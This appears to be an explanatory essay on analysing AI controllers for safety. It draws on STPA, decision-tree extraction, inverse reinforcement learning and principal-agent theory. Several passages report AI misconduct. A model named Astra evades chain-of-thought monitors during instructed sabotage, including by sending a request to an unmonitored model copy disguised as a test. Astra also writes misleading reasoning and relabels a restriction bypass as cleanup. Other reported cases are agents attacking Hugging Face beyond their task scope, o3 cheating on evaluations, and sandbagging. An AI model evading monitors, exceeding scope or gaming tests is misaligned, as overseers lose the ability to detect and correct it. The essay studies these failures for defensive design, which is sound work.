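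The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the network's performance on three small problems: the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Because a tree has a regular structure, Bastani and colleagues could also prove things about it. In the simplified Pong, they tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the player never loses. Their checking software instead found a case where the tree missed the ball, one that millions of ordinary test games might not have found. They fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

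VIPER fills the control algorithm box very well if the engineer installs the tree in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, because the proof then applies to the controller that is running. If the network remains the controller and the tree serves only as an explanation, the proof covers only the tree, and the analyst has to account for every state in which the two produce different actions.

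A divergent goal could make those differences more dangerous, because VIPER weights situations using the network's own Q-values. Suppose the Q-function reflects only passenger comfort, so that gentle braking is worth 10 and firm braking 9 on every runway. Short runways then get no extra weight. If the network's policy is complicated, the copy could be wrong where an error would cause an accident.

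The choice of sampled states also matters. If every sampled landing had plenty of runway, a unit pursuing the assigned goal and a unit pursuing the gentlest stop would both produce a tree with a single instruction, "brake gently". If the sample included short runways, the trees would differ. The gentlest-stop unit's tree would have no branch for runway length, which would be an obvious warning.

VIPER has not made large AI systems readable. It needs a short list of meaningful variables, such as the ball's position and speed, and could not work from the image on the screen. Bastani and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs also need such a list. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that VIPER handles only discrete actions, not continuous ones, and that people can't follow its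 deeper trees. A person can always look up which questions led to a particular action, but can't work through hundreds of them to predict the next action. A language model has no short list of variables, and its possible actions include any text it can write.

### Inferring the goal from the actions

A tree that copies the gentle Autobrake would show that the controller never brakes firmly, but not why. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) considered how to infer the goal behind behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and an algorithm finds a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for a reward under which that policy would be best.

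The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their central result. Let R be a list of the rewards for being in each state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount rewards that come later. Each action a has a table of probabilities Pₐ, which gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. Suppose the observed policy always takes action 1. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

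(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every state. The long-term value of each state under the policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γP₁V, and solving this gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The condition therefore requires that action 1 leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

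A reward that is equal in every state, such as zero everywhere, always satisfies this condition, because the left side is then zero. Under such a reward no action is better than any other, so whatever the controller does is optimal. Observation alone can't rule these rewards out, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows why an algorithm can't reliably detect them either. An agent that is indifferent between all states may happen to act just like one with a real goal, so a method guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would misidentify the other.

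The condition can also mislead an analyst who describes the situation too narrowly. Take Autobrake on the 1,200-metre stretch, and suppose the analyst lists only two states, "on the runway" and "off the end". Firm braking keeps the aircraft on the runway, gentle braking takes it off, and once off it stays off. For a unit that always brakes gently, the condition reduces to

R(off the end) ≥ R(on the runway)

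Judging by the list of states, the unit appears either to give no weight to overruns or to aim for them. The true explanation is that it favors a smooth ride, but the list doesn't record smoothness. An investigator using this list might therefore mistake bad training for sabotage.

Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by preferring those that make the observed action clearly better than the next best, and those with small values in only a few states. These preferences are sensible, but they are not evidence about the controller. More recent methods avoid choosing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. This set is more useful for hazard analysis than a single best guess, which may leave out the dangerous goal.

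More varied observations can shrink the set. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for an agent that adds randomness to its choices according to a known formula, observing it pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. Watching Autobrake on both long and short runways applies the same idea. The result depends on knowing how the agent turns its reward into actions, which for a trained network is part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

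### Why behaviour doesn't separate the rule from the goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that knowledge. They were writing about people, whose choices systematically depart from rationality, but their mathematics applies to any controller. They define a planner p as whatever turns a reward R into a policy π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, so it covers both b and d in the earlier notation.

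For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. This is proved by the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So even an analyst who knows what a controller would do in every situation cannot rule out any goal without assuming something about the planner.

A more troubling case involves a planner that is not trivial at all. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now give this opposite planner the opposite reward:

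(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

An agent that competently maximises R therefore acts exactly like an agent that wants the reverse of R and always chooses the worst way to get it. The table applies this and two of their degenerate cases to an Autobrake that brakes gently on every runway. For the first two goals, the table scores each setting by its deceleration.

| Goal | Decision rule | Score for gentle braking | Score for firm braking | Choice |
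|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth ride | Pick the highest score | −1.5 | −3 | Gentle |
| A rough ride | Pick the lowest score | 1.5 | 3 | Gentle |
| Nothing | Always brake gently | 0 | 0 | Gentle |
| Doing whatever this unit does | Pick the highest score | 1 | 0 | Gentle |

A second landing resolved the earlier ambiguity between a unit that underestimates distances and one whose goal is a gentle stop. No number of landings will distinguish these four, because they give the same result on every possible runway.

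Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't show which row is right, though most people would say the first row obviously is because it is the simplest. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the smooth-ride explanation into the rough-ride one takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program. The explanations in the last two rows are built directly from the policy, so they are close to as short as any explanation of it could be. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is likely to be longer than these empty explanations. The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they argue that it holds in any reasonable language.

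This matters less for an analyst who only wants to predict the current controller, because all four rows give the same predictions. It matters when somebody changes the controller. Improving the planner of a unit whose goal is a smooth ride makes the ride smoother, but if the goal is a rough ride and the planner always picks the wrong setting for that goal, correcting the planner would make the unit brake harder. It also matters when the analyst has seen only some of the controller's behaviour, as is nearly always the case, and uses a supposed goal to predict the rest.

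Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, for example that someone who eats lunch every day is not trying to starve and failing. For a learned controller, the training history gives some support for an assumption of this kind. Training keeps changes that raise the score, so it seems more natural to describe the controller as fairly good at something related to the score than as consistently bad at its opposite. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowing how developers built the system, so an outsider who sees only behaviour can't make it.

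*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes two remaining options, which are to assume a model of how the agent's behaviour relates to its reward, as most methods do, or to learn that model from data. It cites theoretical work by Skalse and Abate showing that assuming a model is dangerous. Learning the model requires examples of agents whose goals are already known. These are hard to find among people, but AI developers can create them by training an AI system to have a particular goal.

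### Reading the model's stated reasoning

Language models also produce text about what they are doing. A chain of thought can contain a belief ("the user only authorised this server"), a rule and a goal, so it could fill every box in the controller model. The METR investigators relied on such remarks to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But the text may not describe the process that produced the action.

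Researchers can measure part of this without knowing the process. Guan and colleagues published a set of tests in 2025, which OpenAI used on Astra. In one type, the researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the change affects its answers. A second model, the monitor, then reads the chain of thought and must determine whether the change had an effect. In other tests, the monitor must identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it tried to cheat. The score depends on both how many cases the monitor catches and how many it correctly leaves unflagged, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every case but be useless.

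In the 2025 results, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and they generally did better still when the chain of thought was longer. Both findings held for Astra, but its chains of thought were less revealing than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's chains of thought being shorter and more often empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared long chains of thought of equal length.

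In some tests, however, length did not explain the difference. In a set of health questions, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them. An analyst who copied that reason into the controller model would have recorded a decision rule that Astra wasn't following. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a way around a restriction as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate concealment.

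OpenAI also measured whether Astra could control its chain of thought when instructed to. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. When Astra was told to think about anything except a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then answered the question correctly.

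OpenAI had asked for the misleading text, so this shows that the model can write it, not that it does so habitually. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a chain of thought is good evidence partly because models have been bad at controlling it. As they get better at controlling it, the analyst needs another reason to trust it. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and it is still looking for the cause.

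The evidence on deliberate evasion is mixed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a reconstruction of the company's own systems, Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that also saw every action caught nearly all of the sabotage. In one case it missed, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a permitted test alongside real work.

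OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's claims about what Astra can't do, including this one, go beyond the evidence. The objection has some force, because failing to find a hidden message is weak evidence that none exists. The limit may also be rising, since Astra can do considerably more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

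The analyst may be unsure which box to fill even when a statement looks honest. In a subset of the AISI runs that were more likely to produce attacks, Astra always considered the scope of its task in its chain of thought, and often exceeded that scope anyway. It also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated, which was true. If that belief is why it attacked, the cause lies in b, and Astra might behave well when the targets are real. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so Astra's remark could be an excuse rather than the cause. AISI is running further experiments. The obvious one is to vary how realistic the environment looks and see whether the attacks change.

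Future models may offer less text to examine. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a network can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought.

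### Reading internal representations

If the text is unreliable or missing, an analyst can look at the network's internal activity. This consists of thousands of numbers, called activations, which change with every input. They aren't labelled, as the "temperature" variable in a thermostat's program is, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

One common tool is a probe. For the gentle Autobrake, an engineer would run many simulated landings, record the activations h at a chosen point in the network, and fit a set of weights w so that the sum w·h comes as close as possible to the length of runway actually remaining. If the same weights work on other landings, the network carries information about how much runway remains. On the 1,200-metre stretch, a probe reading near 1,200 would count against the explanation that the unit had a false belief.

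The network may represent the runway length without using it. To check, the engineer can change the activations during a landing so that the probe reads 2,500 metres instead of 1,200, and see whether the braking changes. A unit with the assigned goal should switch from firm to gentle braking. A unit whose only goal is the gentlest stop should brake as before, because the runway length doesn't affect its choice. Together, the probe reading and this test give much better evidence than either alone that the second unit represents the short runway and doesn't act on it.

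Probes suit the process model better than the goal. The engineer can measure the runway, which gives a correct value to fit the weights to, but can't measure the unit's goal in the same way. The goal may not even be stored as a separate quantity, and could instead be spread across the whole network, the way it is built into D. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, so an engineer who never suspected that comfort mattered would have no reason to search for it.

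OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to monitoring the chain of thought, including monitoring activations. Activation monitoring has the advantage that it doesn't rely on what the model writes. But a monitor for "intends to break the rules" would need reliable examples of models that did and did not intend to, which again requires models whose goals are already known.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

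In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an experiment that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes as an "auditing game". One team trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then trained it not to reveal that objective. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that developers use in training to score a model's answers. Because of these biases, reward models give high scores to certain features that people don't want.

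Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model. They could test its behaviour, examine its internal activity and search its training data. Several teams identified both the hidden objective and the biases it exploited. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

This is some of the best available evidence that a goal box can be filled in correctly, because the researchers could compare the auditors' answer with the objective they had planted. The teams avoided Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice because they had more evidence than behaviour alone. Auditors can use training data to infer what the model was encouraged to learn, much as an analyst can guess at employees' goals from a company's bonus scheme.

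The result is less helpful to most people who would do an STPA analysis. A hospital that buys an AI system, or a regulator that reviews one, will usually have no access to its training data, like the team that failed. One failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible without the data, and that team may also have differed from the others in skill or luck. Still, a hospital that depends on knowing the system's goal has good reason to ask for samples of the data or for an audit by someone who can see it.

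Planted objectives may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Somebody chose this objective, so there was a description of it for an auditor to discover, and the auditors presumably expected to find something. The gentle Autobrake acquired its goal by accident, because its training runways were long. No document in its training data recommends gentle braking on short runways, so an auditor would have to notice which landings were missing from the data. Auditors who expect to find a goal could easily report one that isn't there.

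### What to enter in the controller model

An analyst can record a rule as confirmed when the evidence covers every situation the controller will meet. Examples are a decision tree that has replaced the network, if the proof covers the property that matters, and a rule that separate software enforces on the controller's commands. Test results alone usually justify only a narrower entry, such as "brakes gently on dry runways between 1,800 and 3,000 metres at landing speeds up to 70 metres per second". The controller's behaviour outside the stated range remains unknown. The entry should also name the version of the network, because retraining could change the rule.

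More often, the evidence will fit several goals. The analyst should then list them all, with the test that would tell them apart. After the overrun at 1,200 metres, the list for Autobrake would include the assigned goal with a distance error, and the goal of stopping as gently as possible. The test is a simulated landing on 1,000 metres. Until somebody runs it, the engineers can look for a safeguard that works under either explanation, such as a separate program that calculates the distance needed for a gentle stop and commands firm braking whenever that distance exceeds the runway left. The program also works if both explanations are wrong, provided it has accurate information and Autobrake can't override it.

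Sometimes the right entry is "unknown, assume the worst case". The analyst then doesn't rely on any assumption about the controller's goal when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, and instead asks what would happen if the controller gave its most damaging command at the worst moment. The entry isn't a claim that the controller's goal is to cause a loss. Google DeepMind describes two arguments that a developer can make in a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low). One is inability, meaning that the AI couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, and the other is control, meaning that the safeguards would stop it. A developer can make either argument without knowing what the AI is pursuing.

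For an agent with broad permissions, the worst-case entry might rule out most of the work the agent was bought to do, and a manager under pressure may prefer to write down a reassuring goal instead. A better response is to reduce the agent's permissions until the worst command it could give is tolerable. For example, an agent could be allowed to draft changes to a hospital's medication records but not to save them without a pharmacist's approval. The analyst still wouldn't know the agent's goal, and the pharmacist may approve changes too quickly, though STPA has a good deal to offer on the problem of hasty approval.

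## What principal-agent theory adds

A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't see how the developers trained it and may not know what it is pursuing. Employers, investors and insurers have a similar problem with people, and economists have studied it for decades. They call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. They start from what the agent might want, without trying to find out how it thinks, and work out what the principal would have to pay for, check or prohibit so that doing the job properly is the agent's best option. STPA has no step for this kind of analysis.

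### Hidden action

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes hidden action, where the principal can't see whether the agent is doing the job faithfully, from hidden information, where the principal can't fully judge the agent's abilities or character before hiring it. Different interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem to arise. A principal who knew everything the agent knew could, in theory, write a contract that made even a selfish agent do the right thing. And an agent that wants exactly what the principal wants can still do the wrong thing if one of them lacks information. STPA already covers this second case as a flawed process model.

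Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave a standard mathematical statement of the hidden-action problem. The agent privately chooses an action a, which Holmström treats as effort. Effort and luck together produce an outcome worth x. The principal sees x but not a, and pays the agent an amount s(x) that depends on the outcome. The principal chooses the payment rule to

maximise E[G(x − s(x))]

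subject to two conditions:

E[U(s(x)) − V(a)] ≥ H

a maximises E[U(s(x)) − V(a)]

Here E is an average over luck, G is the value the principal places on the money left over, U is the value the agent places on its pay, and V is how much the agent dislikes the effort. Under the first condition, the participation constraint, the agent must expect at least H, or it won't take the job. Under the second, the incentive constraint, the action the principal is counting on must be the one that leaves the agent best off. If the principal could see a, the second condition would be unnecessary, because the contract could penalise every other action.

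Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 0.25 and require an effort of 1. If she can see only how long the machine runs, he would make no effort for a flat wage, so his pay has to rise with the running time x. The best rule pays (1/4 + x/2)², which is only about 0.06 if the machine breaks at once. The repairman then chooses an effort of 0.5, and he earns less when the machine breaks down early through bad luck. A combined measure of both parties' welfare falls from 0.75 to about 0.56.

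Holmström also showed that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. If the owner could also see which parts the repairman had replaced, she could base some of his pay on that, so that it depended less on luck. STPA recommends feedback mainly so that controllers have accurate beliefs. Holmström's result gives another reason to recommend it, because feedback also changes what the agent has reason to do.

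### An inspection example

Suppose an airline pays a contractor to service its brakes, and the contractor can save 10 (in thousands of dollars) by skipping a test. The airline's inspectors detect a fraction p of skipped tests, and the airline fines the contractor 50 for each one. The contractor keeps the saving either way, so on average skipping a test is worth

10 − 50p

This is positive whenever p is below 0.2, so the airline deters the breach only if it detects more than 20 per cent of skipped tests. It could also raise the fine to 5,000, in which case a detection rate just above 0.2 per cent would be enough in theory. Holmström similarly says that monitoring with some chance of catching any shirking is essentially equivalent to watching the agent directly. In practice, a fine that large would bankrupt the contractor, and few contractors would accept the job if an inspector might accuse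 them by mistake.

Now suppose the contractor can pay 2 to forge the test record, which halves the chance of detection. Skipping the test and forging the record is worth

10 − 2 − 50(p/2) = 8 − 25p

This stays positive until p reaches 0.32. The table shows what the contractor does at four detection rates, where the rate is the chance of catching a skipped test that nobody has tried to hide.

| Detection rate without forgery | Skip openly | Skip and forge | Contractor's best choice | Skipped tests the airline catches |
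|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 6.75 | Skip openly | 5% |
| 15% | 2.5 | 4.25 | Skip and forge | 7.5% |
| 25% | −2.5 | 1.75 | Skip and forge | 12.5% |
| 35% | −7.5 | −0.75 | Do the test | None to catch |

When the detection rate is between 8 and 32 per cent, the contractor still skips tests and also finds it worthwhile to forge records to hide them. An airline that raised its detection rate from 5 to 10 per cent would catch the same share of skipped tests as before, because the contractor would start forging records. An airline that calculated the 20 per cent threshold and aimed for 25 per cent to be safe would still get skipped tests and forged records.

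At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the airline can restore compliance by inspecting more, so that the rate exceeds 32 per cent, by raising the fine above 64, or by making forgery cost more than 3.75, perhaps by having the test equipment send its results straight to the airline. Direct reporting seems best if it is cheap, since it also catches honest mistakes in the record.

The calculation assumes that the contractor knows the odds and responds to them. Reason's research suggests that people who break rules often misjudge the risks and that punishment explains only part of their behaviour.

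### Rewarding what the principal can measure

Fining the contractor for skipped tests could also affect the rest of its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose an agent spends effort t₁ on one task and t₂ on another, and the cost C depends only on the total. If the employer pays α₁ and α₂ for each unit of effort, the agent chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

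α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and even a small bonus on the first task will draw all the effort away from the second. If neither task earns a bonus, an agent that is willing to do some work anyway has no reason to prefer one task, so it may as well divide its effort as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well.

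Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the debate over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own performance rating. Harrington's clinicians, who acknowledged laboratory results without reading them, had much the same incentive.

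An employer can also change what the agent is free to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints as substitutes for performance incentives and say constraints are most useful when performance is hard to measure. For example, a company might prohibit outside work for an employee on a fixed wage but allow it for a salesperson on commission. It can also give one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström described his career as a move from narrow models of performance pay to this wider view of incentives.

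Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, found a similar problem with AI. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, but the AI's reward includes only J of them, and resources are limited. They identify the conditions under which an AI that keeps optimising this reward will eventually make the person arbitrarily badly off. The gentle Autobrake is a small example, since its developers rewarded comfort and it used up the runway to brake gently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can improve if the person can revise the reward over time. An airline could do that after a near miss, but if the first overrun is fatal, the revision would come too late to prevent that death.

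### Adding the incentive constraint to STPA

Most parts of the economic model have a rough counterpart in a control structure.

| Principal-agent model | Counterpart in STPA | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Control action | The command comes with a reason to follow it |
| Signal about the agent's action | Feedback | The agent may influence the signal |
| Agent's interests | Pursued goal, which standard STPA doesn't record | The analyst has to list what the agent might want |
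| Participation constraint | None | A controller may refuse the job or leave it |
| Incentive constraint | None | A new check on each safety constraint |

The last row is the most useful addition. For each safety constraint, the analyst would check whether any controller that must respect it has another available action that would serve its goal better, given what the controller expects others to detect. If so, the constraint needs some other form of enforcement.

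One safety constraint might be that no aircraft returns to service until the contractor has tested its brakes. In an ordinary STPA analysis, the work order is the control action and the test record is the feedback, and the analyst asks how the record might be late, missing or wrong. With the new check, the analyst also considers that the record might be wrong because the contractor gains 1.75 by forging it. The engineers then look for feedback that the contractor can't alter, because a reminder to fill in the record carefully wouldn't help.

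Principal-agent models can't replace STPA, however, because they leave out most of what STPA was designed to find. Holmström's repairman always knows what he is doing and picks his best option, so the model can't represent a mechanic who believes he tested the brakes but tested the wrong wheel. It also can't represent a delayed sensor reading or a sticking valve. And it includes only the interests of the principal and the agent, so the passengers matter only if the airline cares about them. The analyst should therefore add the incentive check to STPA's existing causes.

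The two frameworks share a layered structure. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a language model can be a principal when it gives tasks to other models, which may have goals of their own. In a control structure, this model would appear at a middle level, and the analyst would apply the incentive check to both the commands it receives and the commands it gives.

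### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's training reward to a contract. Ideally, a contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. The paper's example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

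Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, drafting is expensive, courts can't verify some conditions, and the parties sometimes prefer to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each reason in AI: developers overlook side effects, decide that further engineering isn't worth the cost, want behaviour that no known training method can produce, or plan to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every input-output pair.

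Law and custom fill many of the gaps in the instructions people give each other. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or how to treat customers. American common law would require a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, stay within the authority granted and act loyally. The UK AI Security Institute relied on similar implied terms when it didn't tell models what was off limits on the internet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions the way people do.

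One objection to their comparison is that an employer has to take an employee's preferences as they are, while developers create the AI's. If developers can choose what the AI wants, they shouldn't need to bargain with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that the relationship is cooperative in principle, but argue that once training starts with a reward that differs from what people value, the AI and the people pursue different goals. They call a system *weakly strategic* if it pursues that reward in ordinary use and *strongly strategic* if it might rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

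This reply assumes that the AI's goal is whatever reward it was given, but training can produce a different goal, so developers have less control than the reply implies. A developer who notices a divergent goal can still retrain the system. An employer can't do this with an employee, and the hospital that bought the system can't do it either. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes legal scholar Christina Lee's argument that developers act as "shadow principals", who keep a lasting but hidden influence over agents that work for somebody else. The economic model therefore fits the hospital better than the developer, because the hospital has to deal with preferences that another company shaped.

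### Whether economists' results carry over

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems learn to seek influence and people gradually lose control. Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on agency failures. He took Christiano to be predicting enormous *agency rents*, the extra benefits that agents can get because their principals can't monitor them perfectly. In economists' models, these rents are usually modest.

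Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the literature and consulted economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They concluded that the literature neither contradicts Christiano nor gives him much support. AI systems might earn only ordinary rents and still accumulate enough influence to become dangerous later. The models estimate how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what it does with the proceeds. For example, an employee who spends her bonus on a gun and shoots her employer has not earned an unusually large rent in the economist's sense.

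The models are even less informative about accidents in which an AI does something harmful that nobody expected. Nearly all assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, though they don't describe how they searched. They also found that small changes in a model's assumptions can completely change the best contract.

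Hanson objected that this complaint applies to any theory, since all theories rest on assumptions. He also thought that models of principals who overlook some actions could still be useful, even if their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand. He is right that a simple model can be useful, but a developer can't use a model that starts from a list of the agent's actions to find out whether the list omits a dangerous one. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, so "exchange messages with 1,200 other agents" would probably not have been on its list. STPA handles this better because the analyst starts from the loss and can look for ways to prevent it without listing everything the agent might try.

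In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong argued that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so the principal-agent literature is relevant only if institutions can detect and punish AI systems that do the same. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post thought this took the word "contract" too literally. If the contract is a metaphor for how people set an AI's motivation, no court needs to enforce it, because the AI will follow its own motivation anyway. This works only if training produces the intended motivation. Otherwise, developers still have to rely on detection and whatever consequences they can impose.

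Experiments came later. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Phelps and Ranson (2023) with demonstrating principal-agent conflicts between a language model and its various users. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because today's agents act much more independently than 2023 models.

### What an AI agent has to lose

Even if someone can detect a breach, a fine may not deter an AI agent. Kolt observes that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, and may not care about their reputation. Developers could train an agent to care about its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Kolt adds that incentives may address the wrong problem, because AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Many failures do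 come from incompetence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were competent and had written down the rule beforehand.

For the inspection example, this means the 50 may not exist. Suppose the only consequence of detection is that the agent loses its gain of 10. Breaking the rule is then worth

10(1 − p)

on average, which is positive unless detection is certain. If compliance earns nothing, no realistic amount of inspection will deter this agent. Suppose instead that the agent gets 6 for complying, for example by reporting honestly that it can't finish the task within the rules. It now does better to comply whenever p exceeds 40 per cent. An agent with nothing to lose may therefore still respond to having something to gain, provided that its behaviour is organised around scores of this kind.

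The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to respond to expected consequences, but by looking for a way to fool the scorer, much as the contractor starts forging records when detection becomes more likely. An agent that can recognise tests has an even easier option. If it can identify half of them and behaves well only on those, it halves the chance of detection without extra effort, and the threshold with a penalty of 50 rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

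### Selection is not payment

The training procedure scores a neural network's behaviour and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The network doesn't have to anticipate anything for this to work, whereas a contractor reads the contract and considers the fine before deciding what to do, so describing a reward as the model's wage is misleading.

The arithmetic can still be used to predict which behaviour training will favour, though. Suppose developers give an agent 10 points for passing a task by cheating and subtract 50 if a monitor catches it. Suppose also that hiding the cheating takes extra steps, which lowers the score by 2, but halves the chance of being caught. If the monitor catches 25 per cent of open cheating, the average score is −2.5 for open cheating, 0 for honest failure and 1.75 for hidden cheating. Training will therefore tend to make hidden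 cheating more common, even if the agent never reasons about the monitor. This fits OpenAI's finding that penalising cheating can produce models that cheat less detectably.

Training an agent differs from paying a person in two important ways. First, training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries. An agent that never happens to hide its cheating during training could well end up honest, whereas a contractor could think of forgery without ever having done it. Second, the effect of training persists after the scoring stops. For example, o3 cheated on METR's tests even though it received no reward for its scores there. A company that deploys such an agent may not be able to change its behaviour by announcing a new penalty, since the agent may have learned habits that don't depend on penalties.

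*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* takes a step towards a more realistic model. It treats the reward as a contract and the language model as the agent, but assumes that the language model's response is partly random instead of always being the best option. This changes which reward is best for the principal.

### Designing for an agent nobody understands

In their preliminary paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) try to relax the assumption that the principal understands the agent. The designer knows neither the AI's preferences nor its capabilities, and has only beliefs about how likely each possibility is. They don't claim that an AI has desires. On one of their readings, "preferences" is just shorthand for choices that are consistent enough to describe as if the system were maximising something. This is close to how a pursued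 goal works in the controller model.

One of their results concerns *sandbagging*, in which an AI deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Developers often use evaluations to decide how much freedom to give a system, and an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable systems tend to be better aligned, the developer can safely give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities. The developer then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable systems tend to be worse aligned, the developer would like to restrict them, so these systems would do better by pretending to be weak. Bergemann and colleagues find that the developer can then do no better than set one list of permissions for every system.

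The principal-agent model helps an analyst see when evaluations stop working as a safeguard. An evaluation can give a developer accurate feedback about an agent that gains nothing by failing it, but very little information about an agent that benefits from failing. The analyst can't tell from the model which kind of agent a real developer has.

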